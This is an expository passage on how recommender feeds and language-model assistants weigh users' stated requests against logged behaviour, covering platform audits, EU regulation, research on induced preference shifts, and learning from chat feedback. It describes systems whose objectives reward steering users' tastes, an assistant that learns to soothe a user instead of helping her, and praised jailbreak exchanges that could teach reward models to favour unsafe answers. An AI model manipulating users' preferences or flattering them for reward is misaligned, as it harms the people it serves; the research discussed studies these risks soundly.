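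Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the effect lasted when the user's behaviour changed. In each pair of clones, one account kept rejecting the topic for another 200 videos, while the other went back to watching it. They counted a *relapse* if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
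|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button gave more lasting protection, but later viewing could still override it. This matters most for someone who has asked for no betting videos because she is trying to stop gambling, and who then watches a few in a weak moment. But a person who rejected cooking videos in spring and watches them eagerly in autumn may have changed her mind. TikTok can't distinguish these cases using viewing logs alone, but it could ask the user before bringing the topic back.

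The low counts for betting may partly reflect how few betting videos the accounts saw, since an account can resume watching a topic only if the feed still offers it. The differences between topics are also uncertain because each topic had only five runs.

The simulated users were also simpler than people. They had one interest each, never liked, shared or commented on a video, never followed anyone, and rejected every video on the topic without tiring. They also didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one, which might help a real person change her feed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would get the same results. Many TikTok users say that the button doesn't work, and the researchers note that a statistically significant reduction can still disappoint the person who asked for it. Users may also never find the button, which appears only in the "Share" menu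 or after a long press on the video.

### Earlier tests on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick ran a similar experiment in August 2022, described in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Each of 139 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeated a single action 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The researchers counted how many of the first ten recommendations on YouTube's homepage were still about it.

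| Repeated action | Average change in recommendations on the topic |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos watched earlier | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Only the two buttons made for rejecting recommendations, the first and third of these actions, had a significant effect on all four topics. "Don't recommend channel" removed the channel but left similar ones. Deleting the history had a significant effect on three topics. Deleting a video removes it from the log, so the system no longer has to weigh the user's statement against it.

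None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video that was playing. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend mostly on the current video. A person who rejects a topic on her homepage can therefore still see it recommended as soon as she opens one video about it.

They also surveyed 300 adults in the United States. After adjusting for age and gender, they estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users there didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Among people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. People who had used at least one of the two buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested" (4.1 versus 3.4 out of 5), although it did worse in the experiment. Users may have judged it by whether the channel disappeared, which is easier to notice than a decline in a whole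 topic.

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Ricks and McCrosky for the Mozilla Foundation, tested YouTube's controls with real people. As Liu and colleagues describe it, volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. When they pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random. "Don't recommend channel" kept out similar videos best. In surveys and interviews, participants generally said that the controls were ineffective and that getting results took sustained effort.

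The studies may differ on which button is best because they measured different things. Mozilla's study measured similarity to the rejected video, while the later experiment counted everything on a topic. Mozilla's volunteers could also keep watching the kind of video they had rejected, so their logged viewing may have counteracted their rejections. That makes the study a less precise test of the buttons but a more realistic test of what happens when instructions and logs conflict. The study also found that people were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was in plain view.

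Such results can go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier experiments that used automated accounts. The earlier studies had found that following an account influenced TikTok's feed most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also become much less alike. Their videos' hashtags overlapped by about 10% on average, compared with 35% in one of the earlier studies.

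Some of the change may come from the method. Mosnar and colleagues used TikTok's website, and most of the likes and follows were missing from the account data they requested. If TikTok never recorded them, the test can't show how it responds to likes and follows. The conclusions also changed with the measure of similarity and with small changes in what the accounts did. Mosnar and colleagues didn't test "Not interested", and Kaplan and colleagues avoided the website problem by using the mobile app. Still, the relapse counts describe TikTok at one point in time and may not hold for later versions.

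### What Meta lets users ask for

In 2026, Meta offers controls on three apps that accept more than a button press:

| App | What the user can state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Topics to see more or less of, starting from a list based on her activity | Until she changes it |
| Threads | A request for more or less of something, in a public post | Three days |
| Facebook | Topics, and comments in her own words on what she wants | Meta doesn't say |

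Instagram's control is called "Your Algorithm" and uses the interest list from CLEAR. According to Social Media Today, Instagram first tested it for short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April and then announced it for the main feed. The outlet quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this stopped working as recommendations took over.

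Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a Threads user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, such as podcasts. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that the three-day limit may change and that posts shown because of a user's request will be labelled.

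An expiry date suits Meta's examples, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding posts about a television show until the user has caught up. It also prevents old requests from piling up, which was the worry behind Goyal and colleagues' idea of preference debt. But a person who never wants to see diet posts would have to repeat her request publicly every three days, and she might prefer to keep it private.

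The request works as a trial. It determines what the user sees for three days, and her behaviour during that time helps determine what she sees afterwards. Hayes told Technology Magazine that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. If the news-app user asked for science this way but kept opening celebrity stories, her feed would probably drift back to celebrities.

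Facebook lets users manage a list of topics and describe what they want in their own words. After a user presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what she liked or disliked about the post. Her answer can give a reason that the button alone can't record. For example, a user who rejects a report of an actor's wedding could explain that she is tired of weddings. Meta says that recommendations respond within the same session.

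The announcement also says that Facebook combines this text with what it already knows about what the user enjoys, but it doesn't say how much each counts. A user can't tell whether her request has a weight of one tenth or nine tenths, or whether that weight falls over time. CLEAR discloses more about Instagram's mechanism but omits the sizes of the score increases.

Meta's posts don't say how many people use these controls either. CLEAR reports that for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations. This figure doesn't measure adoption, because it leaves out everyone who never declared an interest. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use "Your Algorithm" and argues that Meta is counting on this, because recommendations based on behaviour drive its growth in engagement. It offers no usage data, but its prediction is consistent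 with the earlier findings that few people customise software or feeds.

The performance figures for Instagram come from Meta's own staff. Outside researchers could test these controls with the method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. They could clone an account with a strong interest in celebrities, ask for science on only some of the clones, and keep playing celebrity videos on all of them. The difference between the two groups' feeds would show how much weight the request carried relative to the log.

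### Legal rights to choose a feed

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters that determine their recommendations and any options users have to change them. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 27 doesn't expressly require a platform to publish a number like *w*, so a company could say that it considers both requests and viewing without revealing when a request changes the order of the feed. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must also provide a control, easy to reach from the feed itself, that lets users switch between them at any time.

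Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Platforms commonly meet this requirement by offering a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

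Article 38 lets users avoid inference altogether, but it doesn't give them a right to have a request honoured within a personalised feed. If her app were large enough, the news-app user could insist on a feed that didn't use her clicks, but she couldn't make the app learn which science stories she enjoys while disregarding her clicks on celebrity stories.

A choice of feed also has to last to be useful. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but returned them to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, brought preliminary proceedings against Meta, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to preserve the choice for users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal.

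If a feed resets to the profiled version whenever the app opens, a user who opens it ten times a day has to state the same preference ten times. If she gives up after the second time, most of her sessions that day will be logged in the profiled feed, and an analyst who didn't know about the resets could take this as evidence that she prefers it.

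## How systems change the behaviour they learn from

Ordinary recommendations can distort a log much as a feed that keeps resetting does, but more slowly. Because the news-app user opened some celebrity stories last week, the app shows her more of them this week. She gets to know the people involved, wants to find out what happens next, and opens more. The app treats the extra openings in the log as confirmation that its recommendations were right, although the log doesn't show which part of her interest the app helped to create.

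### Narrower exposure or a changed person

A user's feed can change a great deal in this loop while her tastes stay the same. In the week described earlier, the app showed her 40 celebrity stories and 40 science stories, and she opened 20 and 8. If the app now shows her 70 celebrity stories and 10 science stories, and she opens the same share of each kind as before, she will open 35 and 2. Science will fall from 29% of the stories she opens to 5%.

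She may also have lost some of her interest. But if she now opened one science story in ten instead of one in five, the log would show one opening instead of two, and that difference could easily be chance. Narrow exposure can therefore look like a change of taste, and it also removes the evidence that would reveal a real one. Filling a few slots at random each week would preserve some of that evidence.

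Even a real change might have nothing to do with the app, since she may have changed jobs or found a better source of science news. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that the system's actions caused. To show that one occurred, a researcher has to estimate how she would have changed without those actions.

### Two policies over ten days

Let *u*ₜ stand for what the user wants on day *t*, and *s*ₜ for the stories the app shows her that day. What she wants tomorrow depends on both:

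*u*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*u*ₜ, *s*ₜ).

An app that maximises each day's clicks separately may still change a user's tastes, but only as a side effect. An app that maximises total clicks over many days can raise the total by serving the user's existing tastes or by steering the user towards tastes that bring more clicks. Its objective therefore rewards such steering, even if no engineer intends it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy, for example because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly engage more.

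Suppose the app can follow one of two policies for ten days. Policy 1 offers the mixture she already likes, and she clicks 5 times a day, for a total of 50 clicks. Policy 2 fills her feed with a feud between two actors. The feud bores her at first, and she clicks only 3 times a day for the first two days. By the third day she is following the story, and she clicks 8 times a day for the remaining eight days. The total is 6 + 64 = 70 clicks.

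An app that plans three days ahead would choose policy 1, which has 15 clicks by the third day, compared with 14 for policy 2. By the fourth day policy 2 leads 22 to 20, so an app that plans four or more days ahead would choose policy 2, the feud.

Whether policy 2 is better for her depends on which of her preferences we use to judge it. We use the number of clicks a feed would get as a rough measure of how much she values it. We also assume that once she cares about the feud, the old mixture would get only 2 clicks a day.

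| Who judges all ten days | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user as she is on each day | 50 | 70 |
| The user as she was at the start | 50 | 30 |
| The user as she is after following the feud | 20 | 80 |

The right judge may be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. A celebrity feud seems a poor thing to learn to want, which is a reason to side with the user at the start. But if policy 2 instead introduced her to opera, which bored her for two days and then delighted her, many people would side with her later self, even though the numbers would be identical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found the same with their own examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where a new story around the same mathematics could make an influence seem welcome instead of objectionable.

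### Estimating a shift before it happens

The 2022 paper proposes that designers forecast how a recommender would move people's tastes before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. *Learn from old logs.* A model studies what people saw and what they chose, infers what they wanted at each point, and predicts their next choice.
2. *Simulate the new recommender.* The recommender picks a list, the model picks an item from it, and that choice becomes part of the history for the next round. Many repetitions give a forecast of people's later tastes.
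3. *Compare the forecast with "safe shifts".* These are changes that the designers have some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the recommender chose items at random, which they call the natural shift.
4. *Penalise the difference.* Training rewards the recommender for items that would also have appealed to people whose tastes had followed a safe path.

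If *r̂*ₜ(*u*) is the value of the item chosen at time *t* to someone with tastes *u*, the new objective adds up, over time,

*r̂*ₜ(*u*ₜ) + ν₁*r̂*ₜ(*u*₀) + ν₂*r̂*ₜ(*u*ₜ^natural),

where *u*₀ is what the user wanted at the start and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe paths count. In the ten-day example, assume that her tastes would have stayed put under the random feed. With both weights at 1, policy 1 scores 50 + 50 + 50 = 150, and policy 2 scores 70 + 30 + 30 = 130, so the app leaves her alone. With both weights below one half, the feud would still win.

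Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check a forecast. The users' behaviour followed an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to hold. The researchers also made users more predictable when they held certain tastes, which gave the recommender a reason to move them there. They compared a short-sighted recommender with others that used *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise the long-run total:

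| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but with items that the same users would originally have given a slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

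These figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users. A real company would have only the model from step 1. When the researchers used that model for both training and scoring, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the forecast was least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which most needed correcting. Its forecast total was 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36.

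The method also needs an assumption about how people choose from a list. Its estimate of natural shift is rough, because it relies on a random feed, which also influences people, though not in any chosen direction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes may change in more complicated ways, and that a recommender may not have the same incentive in other settings.

### Eight choices of judge

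The 2024 paper replaces the idea of a safe path with the question of what a system should maximise when its user can change. In the model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each state has its own reward function *R*_θ, which scores the system's actions, and those actions can change θ. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach. The ten-day example is ambiguous in this sense.

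In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at the time of each exposure will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column below shows each one applied to the ten-day example, assuming that policy 1 is also what would happen without the system's influence.

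| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Policy chosen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | 2 | Rewards the system for moving her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, for every day | 2 | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, for every day | 1 | Can lock her into old tastes |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as she would have become without the system | 1 | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
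| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system must not alter her path | 1 | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Hers today, with no thought for tomorrow | 1 | Weakens the system and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer declares correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | 1 | Often permits only inaction |

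Judging by initial preferences can hold users to views they might otherwise abandon, even though it looks respectful because it seems to remove any reason to change them. If the system begins learning about Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Judging by initial preferences can also move people away from their starting point, as in the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his first ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

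ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues designed, allows influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Policy 2 fails because the user at the start gives it 30 and gives being left alone 50. But it would also fail if it were the introduction to opera. For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

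Planning over a shorter horizon doesn't remove the problem either, though it rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late. The paper proves, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of tastes, that a long enough horizon always favours changing the user's tastes if the new ones yield a higher average reward. But a short horizon can hide long-term harm. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and later reduces people's trust in the feed, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for that loss of trust.

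These tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of which wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### What a real feed did to 68 simulated accounts

Measuring how much real feeds change people is much harder. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited earlier research in which the content people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, but wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. Outside researchers can more easily measure changes in what people see.

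Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. Most of the accounts ran in September 2025, and the last four ran in January 2026. They used TikTok's website through servers in the United States. Each simulated a user interested in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and all but the last four also simulated support for one side.

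Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. After a day's wait, it spent up to an hour a day in the main feed. A language model used each video's description and a transcript of its sound to judge whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two. All but the last four accounts also treated cooking videos as a match, which gave the researchers a neutral topic for comparison.

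Half of the first 64 accounts started by watching both cooking videos and videos on their polarising topic. Videos on these two subjects soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, but this barely changed the mix.

The other half of the accounts started with the polarising topic alone and saw cooking videos only when TikTok recommended them. What they were shown depended heavily on the topic. The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 videos about it, compared with 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change. Cooking gradually took over the feeds for these last three topics, but in the politics feeds, politics stayed well ahead of cooking throughout.

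Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally common. TikTok may be holding back topics that attract misinformation. Whatever the cause, the audit contradicts the idea that a feed always reinforces an interest until it becomes extreme.

The accounts that took one side in US politics received mostly videos from that side, and their feeds did not drift towards either side. The last four accounts watched both sides equally but received far more videos against right-wing politics than for it. On a scale where −1 means that every political video opposed right-wing politics, their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. Four accounts is a small sample, and the researchers suggest that events in the country at the time may explain the result. They also note that earlier audits found TikTok favouring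 right-leaning videos.

Each account followed one fixed rule throughout, so its exposure changed but its tastes could not. The audit therefore shows clearly how the feed responds to behaviour. A few chance encounters with cooking grew until they filled feeds that the researchers had set up for something else. But the audit can't show how a real person's behaviour would change in turn. Someone whose vaccine videos disappeared might lose interest in the subject or look for them elsewhere. She might also get sick of recipes by the third day, whereas the accounts liked and bookmarked every one. The accounts were also new, and TikTok may experiment more with new users than with people it has years of data on.

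### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the designs of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram breach the Act. The companies can reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding whether to confirm the breach. If it does, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

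The Commission's first findings on TikTok's design, in February, concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Computer Weekly, the Commission argued that these features put people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. If so, part of the viewing time in TikTok's logs comes from a habit the design created, and a system that treats all of that time as interest will overestimate users' interest. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

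In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Meta. Among other changes, it wants Facebook and Instagram to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make recommendations less focused on engagement (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*). The Commission was also still investigating how the two apps' recommendations affect minors (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*).

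The European Commission's findings of 6 November, also on TikTok, address the loop. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which each interaction with a kind of video brings more of the same, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos. TikTok's system treats this as interest and supplies more, and the Commission believes the repetition can worsen an existing eating disorder. A person whose disorder has worsened may watch even more of these videos, which would appear in the log as growing interest.

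The Commission also believes that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a user's request to see less of something. The "Not interested" audit only partly supports this, since the button outweighed viewing at first but later viewing could bring a topic back. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. According to Cybernews' *TikTok algorithm breaches EU rules, Commission says*, TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's claims were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

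These findings concern whether the companies properly assessed the risks and did enough to reduce them. The Commission can decide that without tracing a change in any particular person, so even if it confirms the findings, they won't measure how far a feed changes what people want.

### Can a system avoid the problem by asking?

Relying more on explicit preferences would prevent some misreadings, such as inferring that someone who fell asleep during a weight-loss video wants more of them. But a system can influence what people say as well as what they click. If the news app asked its user on the tenth day whether she wanted more about the feud, she would say yes and mean it. Asking again later wouldn't help, because her answer would reflect tastes the app had given her.

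The 2024 model covers this case. Its reward functions represent a person's own evaluations, however the system learns them, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if a system fully knew people's stated preferences. There is some evidence that stated preferences do change. The 2022 paper cites research on *anchoring*, the influence of a suggestion that someone has just seen, as a sign that recommendations affect preferences. People who described their ideal feed to an interviewing program also adopted many of its suggestions.

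A user's statements can also conflict with each other. In the 2024 paper's opening example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are clear. If the assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Any assistant that learns to please its users carries this risk, because the soothed user really is satisfied.

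A statement still has two advantages over a click. The first is that a user can make it before she has seen a feed, so that feed can't have shaped it, and it provides a baseline for measuring later changes. This doesn't settle how long the system should follow her request. A lasting edit, as on Instagram, may keep the feed matched to tastes she has outgrown, while after a three-day request, as on Threads, the system soon returns to relying on her logged behaviour.

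The other advantage is that she can say how she wants to change. She might ask the app not to get her hooked on gossip, or to help her learn to enjoy opera. She can't express such *meta-preferences* through clicks, and the 2024 model doesn't explicitly include them, though Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a person can evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. In the ten-day example, her two requests would rule out the feud and allow the opera, even though the feud and the opera would leave the same pattern of clicks in the log.

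## Instructions, memory and feedback in language-model assistants

Few feeds have a control for "help me learn to enjoy opera", but a user can type that into a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT, which can act on the request in its next reply. The company that made the assistant and its earlier users also influence that reply.

### Where an assistant's standards come from

*Custom instructions* are standing text that a user writes once and that the product applies to her later chats, such as "be blunt about my drafts". *Memory* is information that the product carries over from earlier chats. With the other main sources, they make up a mixture of stated and derived standards:

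| Source | Stated or derived | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's published rules | Stated by the developer | All users |
| Instructions from a company that builds on the model | Stated by that company | Users of its product |
| Custom instructions | Stated by the user | That user, across chats |
| A request in a chat | Stated by the user | That user, mostly in that chat |
| Memory of past chats | Partly stated, partly derived | That user, across chats |
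| Ratings used in training | Derived from explicit feedback | All users |
| Chat logs used in training | Derived, mostly from implicit feedback | All users |

An assistant's memory can contain both what a user has told it and what it has inferred. For example, a user might ask the assistant to remember that she is a vegetarian. If the assistant instead infers this from a month of requests for vegetarian recipes, it may be wrong, because she might have been cooking for a guest.

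A user's ratings and chat logs affect other people more in a language-model assistant than her clicks do in a news app. The app keeps a separate model of each user, so her clicks mainly change her own feed. Training an assistant usually changes one model that everybody shares. If she gives a thumbs-up to a flattering review of her poem, she also influences how the assistant reviews other people's poems.

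### Which instruction wins

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its intended rules of behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the core of it as a "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority. The levels, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines them, run from highest to lowest:

1. *Root.* Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override in a conversation.
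2. *System.* Rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. *Developer.* Instructions from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models.
4. *User.* The user's requests, along with some defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.
5. *Guideline.* Defaults, such as those on style, that context alone can change.

Web pages, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision in August 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not the order of authority.

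A user's stated wish therefore ranks fairly low. If a cookery site tells its assistant to discuss only food, a visitor can't get it to review films by asking. Among a user's own instructions, a later one replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If Alice, from the example by Carroll and colleagues, asks for the fast food that she had told her assistant to refuse her, she therefore gets it. This rule makes the assistant predictable, but it favours whichever wish she expressed last.

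OpenAI also limits what the assistant may infer. Contextual cues or a user's history can override a guideline without an explicit request. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. But truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, and OpenAI wants these to change only on explicit instruction, so that any shift is visible. If a user has responded warmly over twenty chats whenever the assistant agreed with her, it may adopt a warmer tone on that evidence, but it shouldn't start endorsing her claims. Feeds usually give inferred interests the same weight whatever they affect, whereas the evidence the assistant needs depends on what would change.

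The document sets out intended behaviour and doesn't control the model as a filter would. OpenAI trains its models to follow the rules but acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Training can lag behind revisions to the document or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

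### Remembering a preference

An assistant can also lose an instruction during a long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI keeps only the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know this has happened, so she can't tell whether her instruction was cut or the assistant is failing to follow it.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants follow a preference from earlier in a conversation. Their benchmark, PrefEval, contains 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question. Some preferences are explicit and others only implied. For example, if a person mentions a fear of heights, talks about other things, and then asks what to see in Paris, an assistant fails if it recommends the top of the Eiffel Tower.

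Without special prompting, most of the ten models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of conversation. Ten turns came to only about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), well within what these models could process, so they failed to apply a preference that was still in their input. Reminders and retrieval of relevant passages helped, but results still got worse as conversations grew longer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do in 2026.

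### From a chat log to a training signal

Developers can also learn from what people do after they read an answer. A typical method has four steps:

1. *Detect a reaction.* A program searches the log for a correction, a rephrased question, a copied passage or a word of thanks.
2. *Label the earlier answer.* Thanks or a copy counts in its favour, and a correction counts against it.
3. *Train a reward model.* The model learns to predict the label from the question and the answer.
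4. *Train the assistant.* Answers that the reward model scores highly become more likely.

If a user asks for a summary of an article, gets 600 words and writes "shorter, please", the program would mark the long summary as a failure. But if she writes "now a shorter one for my daughter", the first summary may have been what she wanted.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such reactions in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. The researchers read 109 conversations and marked each message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking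 for missing information.

Feedback was common under this broad definition, though praise was rare. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model might do better, but the human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other.

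Praise was also a doubtful guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were attempts to *jailbreak* a model, that is, to get around its safety rules. A reward model trained to treat this praise as a sign of quality would learn to give unsafe answers high scores.

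Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. They skipped the reward model in their main method. Instead, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers, and the researchers trained two smaller and weaker models on them. In one version it saw only the question, and in another it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. For comparison, they tried an existing method, KTO, that makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. These are the results for one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat:

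| What the model learned from | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Harder questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and criticism (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on new answers written with the complaints in view gave the best score on short questions but the worst on harder ones. Scores on harder questions were lower than with new answers written without the complaints, for both small models and both collections of chats. Mistral-7B, the other small model, still did far better on harder questions than it had before training. On short questions, using the complaints beat training on random questions in three of the four combinations of model and chat collection.

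Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the harder benchmark contains clearer, more detailed requests. Training on complaints teaches a model to supply what people wanted but didn't ask for, which may make it follow their explicit requests less closely. If so, learning to infer preferences can weaken a model's ability to follow stated ones. They haven't tested this directly, and the harder tasks may instead have been beyond what small models could learn from such data.

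### Answers that nobody copied

Copying an answer is less ambiguous than a remark that might be a complaint. But a user who doesn't copy an answer hasn't necessarily rejected it, just as a household hasn't necessarily rejected the television programmes it never watched. People copy a useful paragraph into a report, but they seldom copy a pleasant reply about their weekend.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, developed a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

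*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*,

where *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer and *T* is 1 if she was in a position to act on it. She copies only when both are 1. Suppose 60% of users like a certain factual answer and 60% like a certain casual reply, but that the chance of being ready to copy is 80% for the first and 10% for the second. The users then fall into four groups:

| Group | Factual answer | Casual reply | In the log |
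|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it, ready to copy | 48% | 6% | Copy |
| Liked it, not ready to copy | 12% | 54% | Nothing |
| Disliked it, ready to copy | 32% | 4% | Nothing |
| Disliked it, not ready to copy | 8% | 36% | Nothing |

If *y* is the chance that a user likes the answer and *t* the chance that she is ready to copy, then the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

*y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*).

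This gives 0.12/0.52, or 23%, for the factual answer, and 0.54/0.94, or 57%, for the casual reply. If the user doesn't copy the text, that is strong evidence against the factual answer but almost none against the casual reply. A program that counted both as failures would train the assistant to treat casual conversation as bad.

*y* and *t* aren't known in advance, so ImplicitRM trains a predictor for each. It uses them to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group, then adjusts the predictors to fit those estimates. It repeats this many times, and the predictor for *y* becomes the reward model.

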